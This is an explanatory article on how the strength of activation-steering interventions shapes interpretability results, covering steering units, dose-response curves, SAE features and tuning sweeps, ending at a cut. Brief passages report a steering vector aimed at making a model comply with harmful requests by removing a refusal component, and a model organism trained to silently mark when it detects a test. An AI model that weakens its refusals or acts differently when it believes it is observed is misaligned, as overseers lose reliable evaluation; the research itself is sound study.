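# How the Choice of Intervention Strength Shapes Interpretability Findings

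## What is an intervention, and what does its strength measure?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies the internal computations of a trained neural network in order to explain its behaviour. Many of its claims have the form "this part of the model represents honesty" or "this direction controls refusal". Researchers test such claims with interventions. An intervention is a deliberate change to a model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way from input to output, made to see how the model's behaviour changes. The most common kind adds a vector to the activations, and the researcher has to choose its size. A vector that is too small may do nothing, and a very large one turns the output into nonsense. Between these extremes, the effect depends on the size chosen. Different papers state that size in at least four different units, and the same coefficient,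 such as 10, can be a small change in one model and a large change in another.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Llama 2 7B Chat, a small Meta model used in many steering experiments, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary. These scores determine each token's probability of coming next.

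A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It adds to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the work of layer ℓ as

h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attention_ℓ + MLP_ℓ

where the attention part moves information between token positions and the MLP part (a small network inside the layer) transforms the vector at each position separately. Follow the equation back to the start and the vector at any layer turns out to be the original token vector plus the sum of everything the earlier layers added. This running vector, one per token, is the residual stream. Because the layers themselves work by addition, an experimenter can add a vector of her own, and the later layers will process it along with the rest.

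### Why correlation is not enough

The easier way to study activations is to leave them unchanged and train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property from them. If a probe can predict from layer 15 that the model is about to refuse a request, then information about refusal is present at that layer, but the model may not use it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts the evidence by computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, whose first rung is association and whose second is intervention. According to the paper, a probe could also predict refusal because an earlier layer encodes some other concept that affects both the activations and the refusal. To test whether the model uses the information at layer 15, researchers have to change the activations there, leave the rest of the computation intact, and observe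 what the model does.

Probes can also mislead when the token they read already contains the answer. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of emotion directions in a model that handles images as well as text, trained probes to recover which of four emotions a picture evoked. With activations from the first token of the model's answer, the probe scored 66% at the first layer, against 25% by chance. With activations from the last token of the prompt, before the answer begins, accuracy at the same layer fell to chance.

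An intervention supports a stronger but still limited claim. According to Joshi and colleagues, a researcher can conclude that intervening at a given place changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that they have found the refusal mechanism. Barez and colleagues give one reason for this caution, which is that an intervention can affect several features at once or produce the behaviour through a pathway that does not correspond to any clean mechanism. The tested conditions include the intervention's strength, which is easy to overlook.

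### The steering equation

Most of the experiments on strength use one equation:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the residual-stream vector at one layer and one token position, and h′ is the vector that replaces it. The steering vector v is a direction that supposedly corresponds to a concept or behaviour. The coefficient α is the strength of the intervention. A positive α pushes h towards the concept, a negative α pushes it away, and α = 0 leaves the model unchanged.

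The added vector, αv, has length |α| × ‖v‖, where ‖v‖ is the length of v (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). For example, v = (3, 4) has length 5, so an experimenter who sets α = 2 adds (6, 8), which has length 10. A colleague who first shrinks v to length 1, giving (0.6, 0.8), needs α = 10 to add the same vector. The two will report different strengths, 2 and 10, for the same intervention.

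### Where the vector comes from

The usual recipe subtracts averages. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, follow the version that Nina Rimsky and colleagues introduced as Contrastive Activation Addition. Each prompt contains a question and two possible answers, labelled A and B, one of which shows the behaviour of interest (flattering the user, say) while the other does not. The researchers record the activation at the position of the answer letter, once for the positive answer (h⁺) and once for the negative (h⁻). The difference-in-means vector over N such pairs is

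v = (1/N) Σ (h⁺ − h⁻)

The question is the same in both halves of a pair, so most of its contribution cancels. The vector reflects whatever differs consistently between the two answers, which may include more than the behaviour. If the flattering answer were always A, the vector would partly encode the letter A, which is why Tan and colleagues shuffled the letters.

The number of pairs varies. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, built a flattery vector from 900 pairs and a corrigibility vector (roughly, willingness to accept correction) from 204. Some researchers don't use matched pairs. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, averaged the activations for sentences about a concept such as Paris and subtracted the average for neutral text.

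Sparse autoencoders offer a different source of directions, one that needs no contrasting examples. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few components from a very large stock:

h ≈ b + f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …

Each wᵢ is a fixed direction, each fᵢ is the amount of that direction present on the current token, and b is a constant. Researchers call the components "features" and usually label each one by looking at the texts on which its fᵢ is high. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 of them were active on an average token.

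A researcher can steer with a feature by adding a multiple of wᵢ, exactly as in the steering equation. The alternative is to clamp the feature, which means fixing fᵢ at a chosen value whatever the text. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark of steering methods, sets out the procedure: replace the feature's activation with k times its maximum m, run the SAE's reconstruction, and put back the part of h that the SAE had failed to reconstruct. Everything except the chosen feature then cancels, leaving

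h′ = h + (k·m − fᵢ)wᵢ

Clamping is the steering equation with a coefficient that changes from token to token. The coefficient is k·m where the feature was inactive and, for positive k, smaller where it was active. Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its maximum activation, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

### Removing a direction

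Researchers also ask what happens when a direction is absent. They compute how far h extends along the direction, and subtract that much:

h′ = h − (h·v̂)v̂

where v̂ is the steering vector scaled to length 1 and h·v̂ is the component of h along it. Afterwards that component is zero. The activation itself fixes the size of the subtraction, so the experimenter has no coefficient to tune, and this makes removal a useful companion to steering. Steering tests whether a direction can produce a behaviour. Removal tests whether the behaviour depends on it.

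*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) fitted a direction at layer 40 of a model and removed it from all 80 layers, since later layers could otherwise write it back. A response pattern the paper calls derailing fell from 21 of 50 test items to 9 in one half of the data, and from 23 of 50 to 5 in the other. Removing the direction therefore eliminated most of the derailing, but not all of it.

Removal still requires choosing which direction to remove and where. It can also cause a general disturbance in the model that is unrelated to the concept. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) checked for this by running the same removal on a model whose direction had already failed the paper's validation test. If behaviour had changed there too, general disturbance from the removal would have been the likely cause.

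### Four units of strength

The simplest unit of strength is the raw coefficient α. As the toy example showed, it means little without the length of v.

A second convention keeps v at its original length after averaging. Setting α = 1 then adds the average difference between positive and negative examples, which keeps the change close to differences that occur in real data. Tan and colleagues used this convention with multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5. Its drawback is that strengths can't be compared directly with those in papers that define "1" differently. In the *FearCaut-Qwen* model, the steering vectors had natural lengths of 33 to 59, at layers where the residual stream's average length was 244 to 391. A strength of 1 in units of residual length would have been about seven times as large as a strength of 1 in units of the vector's length.

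The third unit is that fraction of the residual length. Raj defines it as

η = |α| × ‖v‖ / r

where r is the average length of the unsteered activations at the chosen layer. There is a mechanical reason to prefer it. The components of a layer rescale the residual stream before they process it, so what reaches them is the share of the total that the push makes up. Wu and colleagues show what can go wrong without the correction. One and the same raw coefficient amounted to anything from 0.12 to 0.27 of the residual length across the Qwen3 family of models, with no clean relation to model size. In raw units, larger models had looked easier to steer. That trend disappeared when they corrected the unit, and it also disappeared when they corrected either the score or the way they had picked the layer and strength.

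One difficulty with the fraction is choosing which activation length to divide by. Raj uses an average, while *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) scales the push with each token's own activation. An average describes some models better than others. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) reports that activation lengths cluster fairly tightly in the middle and later layers of Llama and Qwen models but vary much more in Gemma.

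Nor do equal fractions guarantee equal effects. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026) the coefficient scales with the residual length, which rose from about 75 at layer 22 of a small model to about 188 at layer 24. The same coefficients then pushed about 2.5 times as hard in absolute terms, and the paper blames this for the incoherent text at layer 24. As fractions, the pushes at the two layers should have been the same. (Some researchers sidestep lengths altogether and match interventions by how much they change the output probabilities.)

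The fourth unit, used for SAE features, is a multiple of the feature's maximum activation, like the ten in the Golden Gate example. The maximum depends on which texts someone searched to find it. *AxBench* used maxima from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE features, for its main results, and tried maxima from its own evaluation data as a variant. A reader needs both the maximum and the typical length of a residual activation to convert "ten times the maximum" into a fraction of that length.

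Real lengths show how much the unit matters. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) measured the average residual length in three models over the tokens of their test prompts. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from these lengths by division, for a steering vector of length 1.

| Model | Layer | Average residual length | Push at α = 10 | α needed for a 10% push |
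|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct | 20 | 1,577 | 0.6% | 158 |
| Gemma-2-2B-it | 20 | 772 | 1.3% | 77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 19 | 35 | 29% | 3.5 |

A coefficient of 10 barely changes the Qwen model's activations but shifts the Llama model's by more than a quarter of their length. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen therefore tested coefficients up to 1,000 on Qwen, 400 on Gemma and 10 on Llama. A coefficient of 1,000 on Llama would have produced a push about 29 times as long as the activation. Even within one model, the ratio of push to activation is approximate. Qwen's activations averaged only about 840 in length on the tokens it generated, so a push of fixed length was nearly twice as large relative to the activation in the reply as in the prompt.

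### What the experimenter has to choose

Strength is only one of the settings behind a steering result. A complete description of an experiment covers seven:

- The direction, including the examples or the SAE that supplied it.
- The strength, with its unit and the range of values the researcher tried.
- The layer. Tan and colleagues used layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat, while Raj's search of Qwen2.5 7B Instruct settled on layers 17 to 19 of 28.
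- The token positions. Tan and colleagues steered only the last token; Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered every token of the prompt and the reply.
- The prompts on which the researcher measures the effect, which may or may not resemble those that produced the vector.
- The score. It might be the gap between the logits of two answer letters, the probability of a complete answer, or a judge's rating of free text.
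- The coherence threshold, meaning the minimum quality a setting must keep to be eligible for selection. The *FearCaut-Qwen* rule demanded at least 85% of the unsteered model's accuracy, and rejected any strength at which the target emotion made up more than 80% of the answers.

After a first pass over every layer, Raj tested nine layers with eight nonzero coefficients each, which makes 72 versions of the intervention for one behaviour in one model. All 72 used the same prompts, token positions and score.

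## What happens to a model as the strength rises?

A dose-response curve plots the measured behaviour against the intervention's strength, including a strength of zero. In steering experiments, weak interventions often change little, and then the behaviour becomes much more common over a fairly narrow range of strengths. At still higher strengths, the model repeats phrases, drifts away from the question and eventually produces nonsense. An experiment at one strength measures a single point, which may lie anywhere on this curve.

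### One vector, two verdicts

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a model has to choose between two answers. The log-odds of the target answer are the logarithm of its probability divided by the other answer's probability. Let them start at −4, and let steering add α, so that they become −4 + α. The target's probability is then

p = 1 / (1 + e^(4 − α))

which comes to 2% at α = 0, 12% at α = 2, 50% at α = 4 and 88% at α = 6. Each step of two units adds the same amount to the log-odds. In probability, though, the step from 0 to 2 is worth 10 percentage points and the step from 2 to 4 is worth 38. A researcher who tried only α = 2 would call the vector weak, and a colleague who tried only α = 6 would call it strong, with the same vector, model and prompt.

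The percentages above assume that the model draws answers at random according to their probabilities. If it always gives the more probable answer instead (greedy decoding), the smooth curve becomes a step, with the target never appearing below α = 4 and always appearing above it.

### A theory of the curve

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derive the effects of α for a model simple enough to solve exactly. Their assumptions are strong:

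- A concept is a set of tokens, and no token belongs to two concepts. Lower-case letters might form one concept and capitals another.
- Every context contains tokens from a single concept, and a next token is more likely after a context of its own concept than after any other.
- The model has no attention and no stack of layers. It stores one vector h for each context and multiplies it by a matrix W to get the logits.
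- It has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly.

The paper acknowledges that real contexts mix concepts and that abstract concepts rarely match a fixed set of tokens. The steering vector v is the usual difference in means.

Steering changes the logits from Wh to Wh + αWv, so each token's logit moves in a straight line as α grows, at its own rate. Because the model is perfectly trained, its logits are the logarithms of the training probabilities, apart from a constant that cancels. The rate for token z is therefore

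M(z) = (average of log p(z) over positive contexts) − (average of log p(z) over negative contexts)

A token typical of the positive examples has a high M. Turning the logits back into probabilities gives

p_α(z) = p(z)·e^(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′)·e^(αM(z′))

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. From this formula, a token gains probability as long as its M is above the average M of the model's current predictions, and loses probability once it is below. The average keeps climbing, because tokens with a high M take up more and more of the total. Sooner or later it overtakes almost every token. The probability of a typical token therefore rises to a peak and falls again, a pattern the paper calls a bump. Only the tokens with the very highest M rise all the way.

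Three invented tokens show the effect. Steering here pushes towards joy:

| α | "the" (M = 0) | "happy" (M = 2) | "ecstatic" (M = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2 | 9% | 50% | 41% |
| 4 | under 0.1% | 14% | 86% |

An experimenter who scored only the word "happy" would find that steering towards joy raises its score between α = 0 and α = 2 and lowers it between α = 2 and α = 4.

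Adding up all the tokens of a concept removes this problem for the target. Its total probability never falls as α grows, and it follows a roughly S-shaped curve like the two-option example. Other concepts can behave differently. Those whose tokens all have a lower M than the rest of the vocabulary decline steadily. For a non-target concept that contains none of the extreme tokens, the theorem's formula sends the probability to zero at both ends of the scale. (The paper's prose describes such a concept as returning to its unsteered value, which does not match the formula.)

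The third quantity is cross-entropy, the standard measure of how badly a model predicts text: the average of −log p for the token that actually came next. Near α = 0 the theory gives

increase in cross-entropy ≈ ½ × (average variance of M) × α²

where the variance is taken over the possible next tokens in each context. There is no term in plain α, so even a small push in either direction makes the model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. Doubling a small strength quadruples this cost. The concept's probability, by contrast, at first grows in proportion to α. Weak steering is therefore cheap for what it achieves, which gives a usable range some theoretical support.

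Real transformers also rescale the residual stream, including just before the output. When αv is much longer than h, the rescaled vector points almost entirely along v. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the logits then approach fixed values that depend only on v and its sign. The model makes the same prediction whatever the user wrote, and cross-entropy stops rising because increasing α further barely changes the output.

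They tested these predictions on eleven language models and twelve concepts. At each strength they sampled 32 answers to each of 12 prompts, and another model judged whether the concept was present in each answer. Most of the curves of concept presence against strength were S-shaped. The exceptions occurred in ranges of α where punctuation marks became the most probable tokens and the output degenerated. Token probabilities showed the bump, and cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text was U-shaped around α = 0 and flat at the extremes. At α = 200, steering towards joy put words like "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter" among the ten most probable next tokens.

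The theory correctly predicts the general shape, but not where the steep part will be for a new model and vector. In the theory, the peak for a given token also moves with the prompt, so a fixed strength can be too low for one question and too high for another.

### The usable range in 2024

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) steered Claude 3 Sonnet with each of 29 SAE features, most of them related to social bias or politics, at nine factors between −20 and 20, a range the post calls arbitrary. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, stayed close to normal for factors between −5 and 5 and dropped sharply outside them. The researchers were surprised that the −5 to 5 range held for all 29 features, and they found a similar range on a set of biomedical questions.

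Durmus's *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (2024) gives an example in which a model completes the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and". Without steering, the model produced several endings, using both "he" and "she". At a factor of 5 on a feature labelled "gender bias awareness", it used "she" and added a comment on the history of nursing as a female profession. At a factor of 12, it stopped mentioning the nurse and wrote about women in elementary teaching.

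Features could have unpredictable effects even within the usable range. As the factor on "gender bias awareness" rose from −5 to 5, the gender bias score rose by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. A feature labelled as an anti-abortion stance increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigration itself increased them by only 3.9%. Prompts could be just as unpredictable. Telling the model that it "generally" opposed abortion produced 83% anti-abortion answers, while telling it that it was "strongly" against abortion produced 68%.

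A range based on MMLU shows that the model can still answer exam questions, but not whether a feature does what its label suggests. The measurements were also noisy, because Anthropic estimated each answer from ten samples, and they cover only 29 of millions of features in one model that is now two years old.

### A feature with two voices

Researchers usually check an SAE feature's label by steering with the feature at one typical strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen treat that check as one cell in a grid whose columns are coefficients and whose rows are directions. A direction can be one feature, several features together, or a random direction that disturbs the activations by the same amount.

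The features come from small models' answers to introspective questions such as "What's a question that fascinates you?" One feature in Qwen3-1.7B was labeled "AI self-disclaimer" because the texts that activated it contained phrases like "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". If the label described the feature's effect, amplifying it should produce at least as many disclaimers as before. The researchers asked the model eight questions about its own nature, twelve times each, at five coefficients. The last two columns of the table below come from a later check of text quality.

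| Coefficient | Answers with a disclaimer | Standard detector: broken | Vocabulary diversity (unsteered = 1) | Answers intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1,000 | 3% | 10% | 0.58 | 29% |
| −500 | 73% | 0% | 0.94 | 90% |
| 0 | 88% | 0% | 1.00 | 93% |
| +500 | 34% | 0% | 0.46 | 13% |
| +1,000 | 0% | 2% | 0.16 | 0% |

Disclaimers became rarer with steering in both directions. At +500, the model described itself as "deep in contemplation and introspection" when asked whether it was sentient, and contemplative words rose from 0.6 to 15 per hundred. Someone who steered only at −500 would have seen that suppression slightly reduced disclaimers and concluded that the label was about right.

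At +500, only 12 of the 96 Qwen answers were intact (last column), meaning that they repeated no five-word sequence and kept a reasonably varied vocabulary. Most of the others began repeating their own phrases. This weakens the example, because it is hard to tell how much of the contemplative voice comes from a second meaning of the feature and how much from the model starting to break down.

The result was cleaner in Gemma-2-2B. Steering a feature with a similar label at −200 made all 36 answers begin in a collective "we" voice, which appeared in 6% of unsteered answers. Vocabulary diversity stayed at 0.98 of normal, and 89% of answers remained intact. Disclaimers fell from 97% to 61% of answers, so most steered answers contained both the "we" voice and a disclaimer. At −400 the disclaimers almost vanished, but diversity also dropped to 0.36.

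For another Qwen feature, with a label about humans creating art, the share of answers with philosophical vocabulary rose from 0% at −1,000 to 50% unsteered and 99% at +500, much as a simple reading would predict. For the Qwen feature labelled "metaphysical questions", the share fell from 51% at +500 to 1% at +1,000 because 89% of the answers at +1,000 were word loops or scrambled text, not because the feature had acquired a new meaning.

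It is still unknown how often labels hide a second voice. The researchers fixed a detection rule in advance and applied it to 12,000 answers generated with the 50 top-ranked Qwen features. It flagged one feature, whose text turned out to be a string of comma-separated words, and failed to flag the self-disclaimer feature that had motivated the rule. In Qwen, most strengths that changed the voice already damaged the text, so a screen for voice changes in intact text was unlikely to find any.

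### Damaged text that passes the check

The 0% entries in the detector column may be too low, because the standard detector misses text that keeps repeating whole phrases. It calls an answer broken only if the answer is under 20 characters long, repeats one word at least six times in a row, or repeats one character at least 21 times in a row.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen therefore measured vocabulary diversity in every setting from which they had drawn a conclusion. They defined it as the number of different words divided by the total number, relative to unsteered answers on the same prompts. Each measure catches a kind of damage that the other misses. When they amplified three features together, diversity fell to 0.35 and no answer was intact, yet the detector flagged 0% as broken. Under strong suppression of the same features, the detector flagged 31% of answers even though diversity was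 0.95.

An alternative test, which measures how surprising the steered text is to the unsteered model, favoured the wrong texts. Repetition is easy to predict, so the feature with the comma-separated words scored only 1.3 times the normal surprise and passed. The contemplative voice scored 6.8 times the normal level and failed, because a coherent change of voice is surprising almost by definition.

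The measure of intact answers is partly arbitrary, because the researchers chose its thresholds by inspection, without human raters to calibrate them. By this measure, though, steering can work while leaving most answers intact. When a Llama-3.1-8B feature was steered at a coefficient of +10, its characteristic vocabulary appeared in 50 to 80% of answers about recipes, engines and tyres, with diversity at 1.09 and 83% of answers intact.

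### Three features at once, and the length of the push

The grid study's other experiments suppress or amplify several features together. In Qwen, the three features were labeled "philosophy of mind", "AI self-disclaimer" and "wonder/cosmos". Suppressing the first alone at −500 did not disrupt ordinary tasks. Suppressing all three at −500 sometimes preserved the layout of an answer but not its content. A recipe for tomato soup came out as "BASIC TOMOATO SOUP RECIOPLEY", with meaningless codes in place of the quantities.

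Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen infer that the features can stand in for one another, so that the model fails only when it loses all of them. There is a duller possibility. Three directions added together make a longer push than one. Here the sum was 1.91 times as long as a single direction, so −500 on all three disturbed the activations about as much as −1,000 on one. A fair comparison has to match the size of the disturbance, and the study reports enough to make it in most cases:

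| Effect | Three features | One feature, same coefficient | One feature, similar push length | Random directions, similar push length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen: philosophical words in practical answers | 89% | 0% | 56% | not reported |
| Qwen: placeholder codes in answers | 9.7% | not reported | 1.1% | 0.25% |
| Gemma: broken practical answers | 58% | 0% | 39% | 1.7% |
| Llama: broken practical answers | 21% | 0% | 12.5% | 0% |

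At the same coefficient, the difference between steering three features and steering one looks all-or-nothing. Much of that difference disappears when the pushes are roughly equal in length. (The Gemma figure of 39% is for a single push about 16% longer than the joint one, so the comparison slightly favours the single feature.) In the Llama experiment, the remaining difference is within statistical uncertainty, and the researchers accept that magnitude explains the gap. The evidence for a joint effect is better in Qwen, but even the 9.7% is only 7 answers out of 72.

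The researchers also drew 50 random directions for Qwen and used them to generate 2,400 answers at a matched disturbance. Only 6 answers triggered the detector for placeholder codes, and most of those were false alarms such as "fiscal year (FY)". In all three models, the kind of damage depended on the direction of the push as well as its length. Random pushes still damaged Qwen's answers. They cut its vocabulary diversity to 0.65, the same as the single feature did, and the standard detector flagged 8.5% of their answers as broken, against 4.2% for the three features.

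Another control tested whether the choice of features mattered. Five other sets of three features, matched for length and active on practical prompts, produced no placeholder codes in 360 answers, so the empty recipes seem specific to the original set. Some of the other sets did more harm by other measures, breaking up to 54% of answers. Ranked by broken answers alone, the original set would be the least harmful of the six.

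### A curve that jumps

Not every curve has a gentle slope or a collapse at the end. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, studied models that answer a request by naming a software tool, such as a weather service or a calendar. For each tool they averaged the activations from two or three example requests. The steering vector from one tool to another is the difference between the two averages, which they add once, at the last token of the prompt. They then counted how often the model named the new tool, over 20 pairs of tools at each strength:

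| Model | α = 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5% | 30% | 45% | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0% | 0% | 95% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 40% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 4B, base version | 5% | 30% | 55% | 80% | 75% | 65% |

Unlike the base version, the first three models have had instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. As α rose from 0.5 to 0.7, Gemma 3 4B went from never switching to almost always switching. In the eight instruction-tuned models with at least 4 billion parameters, the switching rate reached 50% at an estimated α between 0.50 and 0.61. This is unsurprising because at α = 1 the vector moves an average request for the old tool to the average for the new one, so α = 0.5 is the halfway point.

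The jump can occur without an abrupt change inside the model. When Wu and colleagues moved an activation gradually from one tool towards another, its similarity to the two averages changed smoothly, while the tool name changed in a single step. Greedy decoding produces such a step, as in the two-option example.

The instruction-tuned models also showed no decline at high strengths, probably because the push acts on a single token, the model needs to produce only a tool name, and it generates everything after that normally. Despite this result, α = 3 is not safe in most other experiments, in which the push continues throughout a long answer. Even in this task, the base version of Gemma 3 4B peaked at α = 1 and then got worse.

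### A dose too strong to see

A very strong push can also look like no effect. In *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026) had models play 144 simple two-player games with options called J and P. They estimated a direction that tracks how strongly the payoffs favour the action recommended by game theory, and tested whether pushing along it moved the model's preference towards that action. To keep the letters from influencing the result, they presented each game in four versions, swapping which action was J and which option the question mentioned first, and averaged the four.

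In the final experiment, the pushes measured 5 to 25% of the activation's length. Both Qwen models shifted towards the recommended action in all nine tested games where each player had one action that was better whatever the other did. An earlier sweep used doses from −1 to 2. If those doses were also multiples of the activation's length, the strongest push was twice as long as the activation. The earlier intervention saturated and acted as a switch between the answer letters, so Ferraz and colleagues keep it only as a caution about the method.

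Simple arithmetic shows the danger. Suppose the model starts out undecided and a push makes it answer J with certainty. In the two versions where J is the recommended action, the preference for that action rises from 50% to 100%. In the two where P is recommended, it falls from 50% to 0%. The average change is zero. The push has taken complete control of the output, and the summary statistic records a null result. The averaging that protects a moderate dose from letter bias conceals the failure of an excessive one. (The early sweep also used a differently defined incentive direction, so strength was not the only thing that changed between the two experiments.)

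### What one strength can support

Testing one well-chosen strength is enough to show that an effect exists. If a push makes Gemma 3 4B call a different tool, and matched random pushes do not, then that push can change the tool call under those conditions, whatever happens at other strengths.

A negative result at one strength is far weaker evidence than a positive one. At α = 0.5, Gemma 3 4B switched none of its tool calls, and researchers who had tested no higher strength could have reported that the direction has no influence on tool choice. When a result is negative, the intervention could have been too weak. It could equally have been so strong that opposite changes cancelled out, or that the behaviour had risen at lower strengths and fallen again.

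Comparisons between models also depend on the strength chosen. At α = 0.5 the 1-billion-parameter Gemma model looks easier to steer than the 4-billion one, by 30% to 0%. At 0.7 the larger model leads by 95% to 45%, and at 2.0 they tie. A paper that tested only one of these strengths could reach any of three conclusions about steering and model size. For the same reason, a comparison between two vectors needs either their whole curves or a reason to compare them at one matched strength.

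A claim about what a feature means requires the most evidence. Researchers need to test several strengths and both signs of the coefficient, and to check the text at each strength with a method that can detect recycled phrases. Both signs are needed because the new voice appeared under amplification in Qwen and under suppression in Gemma. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tried to use how common the behaviour already was to predict which sign would reveal the joint effect of several features, but their rule was right for only one of three models.

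## How do researchers choose the strength and layer, and how does the choice inflate results?

Because results depend so much on the strength, steering researchers now commonly try many settings and report the one that worked best. The highest score usually overstates that setting's true effect, because chance errors in measurement help determine which setting comes out on top. With 110 settings and an ordinary amount of measurement error, a vector that does nothing can appear to shift behaviour by 7 or 8 percentage points. Researchers can remove this bias by testing the chosen setting on new data. Of the seven 2026 papers compared below, four clearly did so throughout.

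### From hand-set values to sweeps

In the early steering methods, the experimenter chose the strength. Activation Addition, which Alexander Turner and colleagues introduced in 2023, takes its vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Inference-time intervention (ITI), which Kenneth Li and colleagues introduced the same year, pushes the outputs of selected attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part of a layer. A probe ranks the heads, but the experimenter still decides how many to push and how hard. The averaging in Contrastive Activation Addition makes the vector less noisy but does not determine the strength α.

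Researchers often reuse strengths and layers from earlier papers. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) steered two models towards 36 writing styles and considered only layers 16 and 20, which they took from earlier work. Reusing a setting saves computing time, but the setting may not suit a new task. In *Locus*, Tallini, Basile and colleagues (2026) compared their method with ITI and with a newer method that steers the heads of a single layer, using the published strengths for each (5 to 30, in steps of 5, for ITI). They report that the single-layer method steered too weakly in eight of nine tests, partly because of its published strengths.

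The alternative is a sweep, in which researchers test every combination of several layers and strengths. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 layers at 5 strengths each, or 110 versions of the intervention for each behaviour in each model. The sweep still left out the first ten layers, because earlier papers had found them less responsive.

### What counts as the best setting

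Very strong interventions ruin the generated text, so researchers need a criterion besides effect size for choosing the strength. Papers differ considerably in which one they use.

Some researchers choose the strength and layer by judgement. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) fixed the layers at one half and three quarters of the model's depth and chose a weak, an intermediate and a strong coefficient for each, based on "the overall quality of steered outputs". At the halfway layer, the intermediate coefficient produced a push as long as the average activation. Nobody else can repeat a choice like this exactly, and it matters for one of the paper's findings. A vector meant to make Llama-3.1-8B comply with harmful requests left its compliance score at the halfway layer almost unchanged, at 0.014 against 0.015 without steering. Removing a component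 associated with refusal, while keeping the push equally long, raised the score to 0.084. The comparison between the two vectors is fair, but the evidence that the original vector fails comes from a single, very large strength.

Subbiah and colleagues had a second language model score each answer from 0 to 100 for the intended style and for coherence. They chose the setting with the highest style score among those with an average coherence of at least 75, whereas earlier work had generally used a minimum of 50. They first tried whole-number strengths from 1 to 5 at both layers, then steps of 0.1 around the best of these.

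A rule like this tends to produce a setting near the upper end of the usable range, because the style often gets stronger until the text becomes incoherent. That leaves little room to add another intervention without losing coherence. When Subbiah and colleagues applied two tuned vectors at once, at separate layers, coherence averaged only about 41 in Qwen and 48 in Llama.

Other rules protect the model's abilities. Tallini and colleagues measured perplexity, the exponential of cross-entropy, on the openings of Wikipedia articles. They accepted a strength only if it at most doubled perplexity and kept the MMLU score at or above 99% of normal. Among the accepted strengths, they chose the one with the best result on the target behaviour.

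A perplexity limit can decide which method wins. Locus steers only a few attention heads, and only along directions associated with relevant words. When used to make Llama's film reviews negative, it left 11.9% of them positive, while a simpler version that steered the same heads without restricting the directions left 7.0%. Tallini and colleagues explain that Locus would have exceeded the perplexity limit at the next strength on the grid. A finer grid or a looser limit might have reversed the order.

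The highest strength tested can affect results as much as the limit on perplexity. When the researchers built toxicity vectors from an outside collection of comments, the best strength for ordinary difference-in-means steering was 4 in both Mistral and Llama, the highest value they tried. In Mistral, perplexity at that strength was 8.7, far below the limit of about 14.4, and the MMLU score had not fallen. A higher strength might have been acceptable and worked better, so the reported advantage of Locus over difference-in-means steering (an 85% reduction in toxicity against 60%) may be too large.

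In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in words. They then steered the model towards or away from that recognition. For each steering direction and sign, they tried eleven sets of layers at three strengths, and kept the setting that most changed the frequency of § while lowering accuracy on StrategyQA, a question-answering benchmark, by no more than 5 points.

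A limit measured on a few hundred questions is itself noisy. In a finer sweep of the best direction, the strength was the length of the push at each of six layers, as a percentage of the typical residual length:

| Strength | Answers with § | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69.0% | −1.2 |
| 11% | 61.6% | −1.2 |
| 12% | 46.6% | −0.2 |
| 13% | 40.0% | −4.0 |
| 14% | 29.6% | −7.4 |

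Donnelly and colleagues chose 12%, although 13% also met the 5-point limit. Accuracy has a standard error of about 2 points here, so the very small drop in accuracy at 12% is probably partly luck. Any rule that favors settings with little measured harm will tend to select ones whose harm was underestimated.

### Tuning for the wrong thing

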